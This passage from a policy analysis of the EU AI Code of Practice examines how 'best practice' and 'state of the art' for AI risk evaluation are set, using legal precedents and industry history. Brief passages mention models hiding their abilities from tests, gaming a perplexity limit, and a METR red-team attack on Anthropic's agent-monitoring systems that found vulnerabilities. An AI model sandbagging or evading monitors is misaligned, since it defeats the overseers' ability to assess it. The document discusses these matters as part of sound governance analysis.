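The Code's terms resemble these German levels, which strengthens the case that its state of the art does not depend on agreement, but the match is not exact. According to KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art*, an article from a German body for occupational safety and standardisation, accepted good practice must have proved itself in the field and have the support of most practitioners. The Code's best practice needs acceptance by providers but no track record. German safety ordinances also tie the state of the art to comparable methods that have succeeded in practice, whereas the Code includes the forefront of research. An evaluation method from a recent paper that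 nobody has yet used on a commercial model might therefore be state of the art under the Code but would belong to the third level in Germany.

Providers that want to avoid experimental tests can find a stronger argument in EU product law. KAN quotes the official guide to the Machinery Directive, under which a technical solution is state of the art only if it is the most effective, available at a reasonable cost and generally available on the market. Manufacturers do not have to use solutions still in development. The directive's text, like Article 55, uses "state of the art" without "generally acknowledged", so a provider that has not signed the Code could cite the guide. A signatory would find this harder, because the Code's definition refers to research and mentions neither cost nor market availability.

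KAN summarises the third level as what is technically feasible at present. German lawyers usually understand the Kalkar decision as setting a stricter standard, under which the authority must refuse the licence if scientists consider a precaution necessary but nobody can build it yet. The Code has no such rule for test methods. If no existing test can reliably show whether a model is hiding its abilities, the provider can use the best one available, but must set a safety margin that accounts for the uncertainty, and may then have to conclude that the risk is unacceptable.

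The decision also helps providers set risk tiers, which the Code only requires to be "appropriate". The Constitutional Court accepted that nobody can exclude all future damage with absolute certainty. It required the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and the more serious the potential harm, the lower that probability had to be. By analogy, a provider should accept a much smaller probability of a pandemic than of a costly but limited cyberattack. A provider that accepted the same probability for both would struggle to defend its tiers as appropriate.

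### Who has to prove that a method was appropriate

In July 2019 the media reported that hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data. The attack affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that criminals would misuse her data. The first court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU Court of Justice how to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which requires "appropriate" security.

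In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (Case C-340/21, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the agency had to prove that its security was appropriate. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) describes this as the first judgment specifically on those requirements. The judges relied on the GDPR's principle of accountability, under which an organisation must be able to show that it complies. They added that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove that the security was inadequate.

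Providers of AI models also hold most of the evidence about their own tests, so the same reasoning applies to them to some extent. But the AI Act has no general principle of accountability like the GDPR's. Article 55 comes close to one for non-signatories, because it expects providers that follow neither a code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate other adequate means of compliance. To impose a fine, however, the Commission normally has to prove the breach. In practice the difference may be small, because a breach is much easier to prove when the provider cannot produce its results or its reasons for choosing a test.

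The Court also held that a successful attack does not by itself show that security was inappropriate, since the GDPR is meant to manage risks and cannot eliminate them. Similarly, the use of a model in a cyberattack would not prove that the provider's risk assessment was poor. A provider whose model has caused no known harm may still have used inadequate tests and been lucky.

The judgment leaves organisations some discretion over which measures to take, but requires courts to examine the substance of their choice. A court must identify the risks, with their likelihood and severity, and assess whether the measures suit them. It must also look at how the organisation applied the measures and what effect they had, not only at what it intended. By the same reasoning, a well-written Framework would not be enough to comply with the Code if the provider gave its testers only two days and a version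 of the model that refused most of their questions.

The Court ruled that judges need not always order an expert report, for instance if an independent authority has recently reviewed the measures. It also ruled that they must not treat a favourable report as automatic proof. A positive report from an external evaluator would therefore help a provider, but the AI Office could still find that the evaluation used outdated methods.

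The GDPR's treatment of cost does not carry over to the Code. The GDPR expressly lists "the costs of implementation" among the factors that determine what is appropriate, while the Code's definition does not mention cost. Extreme costs could still matter under the general principle of proportionality.

German courts have reviewed nuclear safety less closely. In a 1985 case about a planned reactor at Wyhl, Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled that courts should not replace the authorities' assessment of scientific disputes with their own. IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a pleading in a later nuclear case, recounts the ruling. The two approaches are compatible because a public authority had assessed the risk at Wyhl, whereas the organisation under scrutiny in the Bulgarian case had assessed itself. On this logic, the AI Office should examine a provider's choice of methods closely,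 but a court might defer more to the Office on questions where scientists disagree.

### Whether following the industry is enough

A provider may argue that its tests were good enough because its competitors ran the same ones. American courts dealt with a similar argument after a storm in March 1928. Two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York when they met a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Four other tugs on the same route had taken shelter the day before. All three of their masters who testified had received weather reports by radio. The Hooper and the Montrose carried only their masters' private radios, which did not work properly.

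In *The T.J. Hooper* (Coxe, 1931), the trial judge held the tugs' owner partly liable because radios were so widely used that the owner had a duty to supply them. A witness had estimated that 90% of coastwise tugs had one. On appeal, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the result for a different reason (*The T.J. Hooper*, 1932). Judge Learned Hand wrote that industry practice is usually a good guide to what is prudent but never the final test, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He reasoned that the tugs should have had radios because a suitable set cost little, was reasonably reliable and gave great protection.

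Hand went further than the case required, because he also found that there was "no custom at all" for owners to follow. Some tugs had radios and others did not, and he said that in such a case the more careful owners were right. Later courts have nonetheless cited the broader rule many times. In a 1996 boat-building case, a federal appeals court cautioned that judges need a good reason to find that a whole industry has lagged.

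*The T.J. Hooper* is an American decision and has no authority over the Code. Hand's rule also conflicts with the Code's definition of best practice, which depends on what providers accept. A court therefore could not use the case to turn an unaccepted method into best practice. But the Code also requires a method to be suitable for its purpose, and Hand's reasoning supports the view that an accepted method, such as an outdated question set, can fail that test.

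Hand's remark about the more careful tug owners is more relevant where the Code demands the state of the art. If two providers run a cheap and reliable test that the others skip, the test may not yet be best practice, but the two providers' experience is good evidence that it is part of the state of the art and that the others could run it too.

The two judgments also show that how common a practice appears depends on what one counts. Coxe counted all radios on board, whoever owned them, and found an almost universal practice. Hand counted radios that the tug owners supplied, and found that only one company did so. Someone who surveys AI providers must likewise choose whether to count tests that individual teams have run or tests that the company requires before every release.

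### What a provider has to know

The state of the art changes constantly, so a provider might miss an important paper. The closest precedent comes from product liability. A 1985 EU directive made manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. They could escape liability by proving that, when they put the product into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risks defence.

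When the United Kingdom wrote the defence into national law, it referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The Commission sued, arguing that this wording would excuse any company that took its industry's standard precautions. The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the action in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (Case C-300/95, 1997) because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the law in conflict with the directive.

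The judges nevertheless set a demanding test. They held that industry practice is not the standard, because the directive refers to the most advanced knowledge available, and that producers cannot use their own ignorance of that knowledge as a defence. The knowledge must, however, have been accessible at the time. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, had contrasted research published in an international English-language journal with research published in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European producer could hardly be expected to find.

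This supports the view that a provider does not fall behind the state of the art when a competitor keeps a better method secret. A freely available preprint is accessible even if no provider has adopted its method, and so is a relevant finding from another field such as biosecurity. A provider could hardly claim that a better test it developed itself is inaccessible. The answer is less clear when an external evaluator describes a method publicly but shares the test questions only with selected companies. The method would be accessible, but the questions would not be, at least for a provider that asked for them and was refused.

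The analogy is imperfect because the defence concerns compensation after a defect has caused damage, while the Code sets out what providers should do beforehand. A court may be harsher on a company trying to avoid paying a victim than on one that must choose a test before a release. The defence in the 1985 directive also depends on the knowledge available when the product went into circulation, whereas the Code requires monitoring after release. EU lawmakers have since replaced that directive with one from 2024, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The new directive explicitly covers software and extends the relevant period for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, which brings it closer to the Code.

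### How a regulator can turn practice into a benchmark

Courts clarify an open standard slowly, one dispute at a time. Under EU law on industrial pollution, companies, officials and environmental groups work out the best methods together, which is faster. Large plants need a permit, and its conditions must follow the "best available techniques" for their sector. The Industrial Emissions Directive defines the "best" techniques as those most effective in protecting the environment as a whole. "Available" techniques must be economically and technically viable in the sector and reasonably accessible to the operator, even if nobody in the EU uses them yet.

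A Commission bureau in Seville coordinates the work, so people call it the Sevilla process. Schoenberger (2009), in *Integrated Pollution Prevention and Control in Large Industrial Installations*, counted 33 reference documents since it began in 1997. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012* (2012) describes how a group of experts from member states, industry, environmental organisations and the Commission reviews such a document:

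1. The experts submit a "wish list" of outdated benchmarks and promising new techniques, with reasons and, where possible, evidence.
2. At a kick-off meeting, they agree on the scope of the review, the data they need and a common template for collecting it.
3. They gather figures from individual plants, check them and upload them to a shared system. The bureau verifies the figures, looks for gaps and sometimes visits sites.
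4. The bureau drafts the document, and the experts comment by set deadlines.
5. At a final meeting, the experts try to reach consensus. If they fail, the bureau can still go ahead, and the document records well-founded dissent.
6. A wider forum gives its opinion on the document, and a committee of member states takes part in the decision on its conclusions.

The Commission then adopts the conclusions as a legal decision. According to EU Monitor, they contain binding emission levels, which authorities use as the reference when they set permit conditions. The levels usually form a range, and authorities used to set permits at the lenient end. With a range of 10 to 30 milligrams per cubic metre, for example, a plant could emit 30. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024), which member states had to implement by July 2026, now requires authorities to set the "strictest achievable"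 limit for each installation, as EcoPolitic's *3 main updates in the EU Directive on industrial pollution* explains.

The AI Office could copy much of this process without new law. It could ask providers for data on their evaluations in a common format, compare the results, and publish a document that describes accepted methods and records disagreement. The pollution documents cover "emerging techniques" separately, and an AI version could do the same for state-of-the-art methods that providers have not yet accepted. The Seville bureau invites equipment suppliers to contribute because they know the technology but don't run the plants, and independent evaluators could contribute to the AI document for the same reason. The Office would have to keep some material confidential, as the bureau does with trade secrets, and be even stricter with details of tests for biological weapons risks.

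Binding levels would be much harder to copy. An emission limit works because lower emissions are the law's goal. The numerical minimums that the Code's drafters tried and then dropped had no such direct link to safety. The Commission also aims to update each pollution document within eight years, which is fast enough for cement kilns but would be far too slow for AI models.

### Where the analogies break down

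Older law helps more with legal questions, such as who bears the burden of proof, than with technical ones, such as how many participants an uplift study needs. Three features of general-purpose AI make the technical questions harder.

First, there are few companies. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page describes the Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers". When German courts ask what most practitioners accept, they can draw on large professions whose members have different employers and interests. The handful of AI companies compete for the same customers and may all prefer cheap tests. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of quality, and Hand's warning about industries that lag applies more strongly to them.

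AI also has little accident history. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the judges could compare the tugs that took shelter with those that sailed on. A provider cannot check its test for biological risk against past attacks involving a model's help, because hardly any are on record. This makes it hard to apply German and EU product rules based on methods "proven in the field". *Kalkar* is a better guide, since fast breeder reactors were also new and the judges allowed the authorities to rely on scientific judgement where experience was missing.

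Finally, there is no agreed unit for the safety of an AI model. Inspectors can measure chimney emissions, but AI providers may express the same risk in words or in percentages, so a court would find it difficult to say that one method leaves less risk than another. The court might instead examine which alternatives the provider considered and why it rejected them, although the ruling in the Bulgarian case suggests that good reasons on paper are not enough if the tests were weak.

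## How developers come to accept a practice

Methods become accepted more informally in AI, which has no bureau like the one in Seville to write down best practice. One company publishes a method, others copy it, and an industry forum or government institute describes it in general terms. Governments may then persuade companies to promise to use it, and a code, law or contract may finally require it. The order varies, and many methods never get past the first step. Anyone who wants to show that providers accept a method needs to know which of these steps it has reached, because a method on one company's blog has much less support than one that sixteen companies have promised to use.

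### The safety framework, from company policy to legal duty

A safety framework is a published document in which a company states in advance which dangerous capabilities would require stronger safeguards. The practice went from the first company policy to a requirement for signatories of the Code in less than two years.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties levels of capability to levels of protection |
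| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework, which rates models from "low" to "critical" in several risk categories |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and 16 companies promise at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks of their own |
| February 2025 | The deadline agreed in Seoul arrives, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft publish frameworks around this time |
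| July 2025 | The Code makes a Framework one of its commitments |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to fine providers that breach the underlying duties |

Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. OpenAI and Google DeepMind used other categories and names, but kept the rule that a company must have certain safeguards if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, points out that such "if-then commitments" are compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress, since a company doesn't have to act until a model reaches a threshold. A company that doubts its models will ever help anyone build a weapon can therefore make the promise and expect to spend little on it. This probably helped frameworks spread faster than long uplift studies, which cost money whatever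 the company believes.

In Seoul, the companies promised to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless they adequately mitigated it. The promise was voluntary, and each company could set its own thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, uses similar language in a technical report describing safety frameworks, which refers to capabilities that would pose "intolerable levels of risk" without sufficient safeguards. The Code then added requirements that the Seoul text lacked, such as measurable risk tiers and a safety margin.

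The companies agreed mainly on a format. They accepted that a developer should publish a framework with capability thresholds, but did not agree on where the thresholds should be. A provider can use this history to show that having a framework is best practice, but it needs other evidence to defend a particular threshold. The companies also accepted the framework before they had reliable tests to put in it. Open Philanthropy warned that if-then commitments depend on accurate evaluations, and that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected them to play.

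A practice can also become a requirement before companies accept it. The European Parliament's research service counted 40 measures in the final Code (EPRS, 2025), and the leading developers had not already adopted all of them. For example, the Code requires independent external evaluators, although many companies had told the drafters that there were not enough of them. Hiring an external evaluator only because the Code requires it is weak evidence that a provider considers external evaluation the best method. Safety frameworks are stronger evidence of acceptance because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote theirs before anyone required them.

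### What the industry forum contributes

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its technical reports use common terms for practices that member companies had each described in their own terms. For instance, the report on capability assessments describes a "threat simulation" for biological weapons, which is another name for an uplift study. Novices simulate a core sequence of steps from an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

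The Forum's reports are useful evidence because they come from the group whose acceptance counts under the Code. They also reflect the views of Meta, which did not sign the Code. But a description of a method shows only that the members know it and think it worth describing, not that they use it or consider it the best. A provider that cites a Forum report in its Model Report should therefore also cite what individual companies have written about the method.

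An association also has to find wording that all its members accept. When they disagree about how many participants a threat simulation needs, the easiest solution is to leave the number out. Forum documents will therefore probably help most with vocabulary and the general design of a test, and least with the details that determine its quality.

### Government institutes and summit declarations

At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to set up a network of AI safety institutes to share information about capability evaluations. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and the EU is a member. In joint tests, several institutes have evaluated the same model, partly to learn how differences in set-up affect the results. The UK institute has released its testing software, Inspect, for free.

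The institutes influence best practice indirectly, since they are not providers and their approval does not make a method best practice. The British and American institutes have tested several companies' models before release, so developers see the institutes' methods closely and can adopt them. Free software also helps, because a small provider will often prefer using a working tool to writing its own. When an institute recommends a test that no provider has adopted, the recommendation is better evidence of the state of the art than of best practice.

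Summit declarations have more signatories but less technical content. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). They promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. Google and Meta did not sign, but Google did sign the ten Dumfries House Principles, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). In September 2026, six companies had signed a joint commitment at the White House that included independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

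These promises are good evidence that most leading developers accept outside testing in principle. A provider that refused all outside testing would find it hard to present its refusal as best practice. The promises don't help much with harder questions, such as how much time testers should have and whether they need a version of the model without safeguards.

### The Signatory Taskforce and the AI Office's workshops

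The Code's signatories meet in the Signatory Taskforce, which began work on 30 January 2026 and is chaired by the AI Office. The European Commission says the Taskforce's purpose is to facilitate a coherent application of the Code. Its March meeting covered shared forecasts and harmful manipulation. Forecasts suit joint work because the Code requires providers to estimate when their models will pass the next risk tier and lets them use estimates they have produced together.

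The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered the safety and copyright chapters, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The AI Office discussed how information about how models are used and behave in the real world could support monitoring and risk assessment after release. Such information could complement providers' pre-release evaluations, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The meeting also covered marginal-risk clauses, which let a provider relax its safeguards if competitors release comparably dangerous models without them.

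The Taskforce is the channel most like the Sevilla process, because companies and officials discuss the same practices in one place. But the Sevilla process includes environmental groups as full members of its expert group, and the Taskforce has no equivalent. The Taskforce's membership also differs from the group that determines best practice, since it includes signatories that have no model with systemic risk and leaves out Meta. If a topic is on the agenda, that mostly shows that companies and the AI Office consider it worth discussing, and perhaps that they have not settled it.

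Signing also leads companies to describe their methods in the Code's terms. At the end of July 2026, days before the Commission could impose fines, OpenAI set out how its safety work matches the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Such a statement is direct evidence of what a provider accepts, but the company has an interest in presenting its existing practices as what the Code requires.

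The AI Office uses workshops to develop criteria in areas that still have little established practice. On 15 July 2026, it presented a draft system for scoring external evaluators to experts from 19 organisations, which it had chosen partly for their record of high-quality evaluations. Under the proposal, evaluators must understand the relevant risk, be skilled in testing, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (October 2026) notes that participants responded positively but raised concerns and suggested clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence. The AI Office published its answers as its current views, which may change as the field develops.

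The AI Office's use of the scoring system would not by itself make it best practice, but providers that have to defend their choice of evaluator will want one with a high score. Within a year or two, the criteria could describe what providers actually accept. The final draft of the Code removed the AI Office's explicit power to confirm or exclude methods, but the Office can still influence best practice by announcing how it will judge the evidence.

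Embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside a company, is at an earlier stage. Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The European AI Office has called a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. One company's plan and one workshop do not show that developers have accepted the practice, but it could be starting to follow the same path as safety frameworks.

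Secrecy could slow developers' acceptance of a practice. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusually extensive access when it studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it could accelerate other developers. That is a legitimate concern, but other companies cannot adopt or criticise an assessment without seeing the evidence behind it. Methods spread more easily when an evaluator can publish the design of a test, even if it has to withhold the results.

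### A yardstick under negotiation in late 2026

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about a possible shared measure of AI progress. The measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a test text of *N* tokens, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it. Then

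log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A lower score means better prediction. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss", and measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

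OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores back to GPT-3.5 and proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length, including his wish for "an industry standard". Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but did not know which ones. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the idea on 23 November.

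A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed it in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed loosening the limits as safety methods improve and requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argued that shared rules keep cautious companies from falling behind. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Altman had also linked the idea to an agreement with the White House under which companies would establish "standards and best practices". The blog urged Anthropic to publish its own scores or explain what was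 wrong with the measure.

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calling loss an excellent research tool but seeing drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises two of the problems Kaplan raised. A limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, even though it is difficult to make models trained this way behave as intended, and companies could meanwhile find better ways to train models.

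Pretraining loss can miss substantial differences in capability. OpenAI's own GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and Lorica explains that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Under a perplexity limit, the two models would have counted as equal. Pachocki had himself listed advances outside pretraining as one of the measure's four weaknesses, so the companies disagree less about whether this weakness exists than about how much it matters.

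Companies could also game the measure by making their models look worse at prediction than they are, since the limit would apply to scores that are too good. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a capable model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. A single such token in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might find it hard to tell whether an unusual training method is a trick or an honest choice.

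Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one in sixteen. The first reads the word as a single token, so its perplexity per token is 16. The second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one in four, so its perplexity per token is 4, even though it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. If a standard set a limit on perplexity per token, Anthropic's models would look closer to that limit than they are. Measuring per character would remove this distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test text. But the example shows how a technical detail in a standard can burden one competitor more than another.

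Larsen and colleagues share Kaplan's worry that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit holds. They add that companies could then catch up very quickly if the limit were lifted or one company broke it. They still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates, because companies could improve an imperfect standard over time.

By early December 2026, two companies had published their loss curves, but they had not agreed on a limit. Neither practice had the general acceptance that the Code's definition of best practice seems to require. Perplexity also measures general ability and provides no specific information about biological weapons or cyberattacks, so it could not replace the evaluations in a full assessment. It might work better as a trigger. For example, a provider could run the Code's lighter interim checks each time the model's loss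 falls by a set amount during training.

Perplexity could also be useful to the Commission, which may replace the outdated computation threshold in Article 51. A METR employee quoted in *Don't Worry About the Vase* thought perplexity was a better basis for pacing than computation alone, because developers keep getting more capability from the same computing power.

Anthropic has proposed other measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Each company has published its own figures for the measures it proposed. If other developers begin to report one of these measures, that would be an early sign that it is becoming accepted.

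### Whether providers could lower the standard together

Since the Code defines best practice by what providers accept, the companies under supervision help set the standard for their own conduct and could lower it. If uplift studies are expensive and a question set is cheap, all providers save money by treating the question set as good enough. They would all still meet best practice, because the standard itself would have dropped. This could happen without planning if each company sees that no others run uplift studies and stops defending them in its publications.

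Some evidence suggests that industry influenced the Code itself. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, reported in April 2025 that model providers had taken part in dedicated workshops with the chairs, while other participants had less access. Several changes between drafts also suited providers. The drafters dropped the numerical minimums for evaluations and the AI Office's power to list methods as insufficient, and they made best practice depend on providers instead of a wider group of experts.

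Providers' access to the drafting process does not prove that they influenced the text, and the drafters had a good reason to drop the numerical targets. Providers also had information the drafters needed, such as how long an evaluation takes. Other changes, such as defining the state of the art without reference to industry consensus, went against the industry's interests.

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* factsheet, independent experts led the drafting, and member states and international observers took part. This common reply answers the charge that companies wrote their own rules in 2025, but it leaves open the worry about what happens afterwards. The experts' work ended with the final text, while the content of best practice depends on what providers accept each year.

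The Code's definition of the state of the art is a better safeguard because it does not depend on providers' agreement and it governs most of the methods that produce evidence. If all providers abandoned uplift studies while university researchers kept improving them, those studies could still be at the forefront, and a provider that used a question set instead would have to explain why it was just as good. Even where best practice is enough, the method must be suitable for the decision.

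The danger is greatest for the risk tiers and the safety margin, which only have to be "appropriate". Research can show that a test misses certain capabilities, but research alone cannot settle how much risk a company should accept. So providers that gradually moved their tiers upwards together would be harder to challenge than providers that all used an outdated test. The AI Office could ask them to justify each change separately, and should give little weight to the argument that competitors have done the same.

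Competition can also lead developers to favour stricter practices. A developer with a large safety team might want demanding tests to become best practice because they would take up a larger share of its smaller rivals' budgets. The AI Office therefore has reason to ask who benefits from a proposed practice, even when it looks strict.

### What competition law allows

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Under this rule, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million in July 2021 for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. All three had the technology to clean emissions more thoroughly than the law required, but the Commission found that they had agreed not to compete on doing so. An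 agreement among AI providers not to test more thoroughly than the Code requires would be open to the same objection.

Working together on methods is much safer. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, agreements on technical standards normally raise no concerns if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and access to it is fair. Providers can therefore design a biology test together, publish it and recommend a minimum number of participants, as long as each company can do more. They should not exchange release dates, prices or product plans while doing this work, and the AI Office's presence would not make such an exchange lawful.

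Competition law does little to stop testing standards from gradually declining when providers have no contact with each other. If each provider decides on its own that a cheap test is enough, there is no agreement to prohibit. Only the Code's suitability and state-of-the-art requirements can address that case.

A shared perplexity limit is legally riskier than a shared test. Article 101 specifically mentions agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and a promise not to train better models comes close to that description. In Kaplan's description of the proposal, companies could "individually" use the measure to pace development. Companies that each decide alone have not made an agreement, but competitors that discuss a common limit and then all adopt it could still break the law.

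The companies could ask for an exemption under Article 101(3). They would have to show that the limit brings real benefits, that consumers receive a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable and that enough competition remains. OpenAI's argument that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind is relevant to whether a joint limit is indispensable. It is less clear whether a lower risk of catastrophe is a benefit the exemption covers. If legislators imposed the limit, the problem would largely disappear, because companies do not breach Article 101 when the law leaves them no choice.

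## Measuring how widely a practice is accepted

A provider that calls its method best practice is claiming that other companies accept it as the best way to assess or mitigate a risk. Anyone can check such a claim by counting companies, but the result depends heavily on how broadly they define the practice. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all twelve AI companies that had published a safety framework included some form of accountability. The non-profit SaferAI examined the same companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and gave seven of the twelve a score of zero for internal audit. Both findings can be right because internal audit is only one form of accountability.

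### A procedure for counting

The Code does not prescribe a way to measure acceptance. The following procedure fits its definition of best practice:

1. Fix the date. Best practice is what providers accept at a given time, so the count should describe the time when the provider chose its method.
2. Define the group. Under the Code, this means the providers of models with systemic risk, whether or not they have signed.
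3. State the practice in enough detail that two people would agree on whether a company follows it.
4. Collect evidence on every company in the group, including those that seem unlikely to follow the practice.
5. Classify each company as following the practice, not following it or unknown, and record how strong the evidence is.
6. Compare the result with a threshold chosen before the count.

The date of a survey matters because companies revise their frameworks often. The METR and SaferAI surveys both used version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticised the new version for replacing a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. Someone who relied on the older surveys for a release in summer 2026 would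 credit Anthropic with a commitment it had already withdrawn.

Measuring how widely a practice is accepted requires a precise description of the practice, as one biology test shows. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the safety reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three companies had used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI and Google DeepMind used an easier format with one correct answer per question, whereas the test's designers recommend asking for every correct answer. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the easier format, but o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% on the recommended one. Saying that all three companies use the test would therefore be true, but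 would hide a difference in format that determines whether the test can detect progress.

Reed and colleagues also offer a good model for the classification step. For most tests, two of the three researchers independently judged whether the report met each item on a checklist, noting their reasons and the passages they relied on. All three then discussed the disagreements and settled the few that remained by majority vote. They then sent their conclusions to the companies' safety teams and invited objections. Inviting objections is especially useful when counting practices, since a company can point to a document that the researchers missed.

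The threshold is harder to justify, because the Code contains no number. If acceptance has to be general but not unanimous, two thirds or three quarters would be defensible. The choice may make no difference in a small group. With eight companies, for example, both fractions require six. A careful analyst would still report the count, so that readers can apply a different threshold.

### How strong the evidence is

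Public evidence that a company follows a practice comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest:

- a promise in a framework;
- a description in a published safety report on a particular model;
- results published together with the methods behind them;
- confirmation by an outside evaluator who has seen the work.

A promise shows what a company was willing to commit to, which is relevant to acceptance, but the company may not keep it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but SaferAI noted that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report.

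A description shows that the company applied the practice at least once, but it may be too thin to show what the company did. Reed and colleagues could not tell from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 whether a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons tested simple recall or the ability to plan. Publishing one sample question, redacted if necessary, would have helped.

When companies publish their methods along with their results, other experts can judge the quality of the work, but few reports do this fully. Reed and colleagues checked three reports against STREAM, a list of details that readers need to interpret a chemical or biological test. At least one of the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, and eight of them fully. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the conditions under which the company would have changed its conclusion. These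 were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025, so the average report probably met fewer criteria.

Outside confirmation is the strongest evidence when the evaluator had good access and could publish freely. In March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that the systems are in use and that they had weaknesses.

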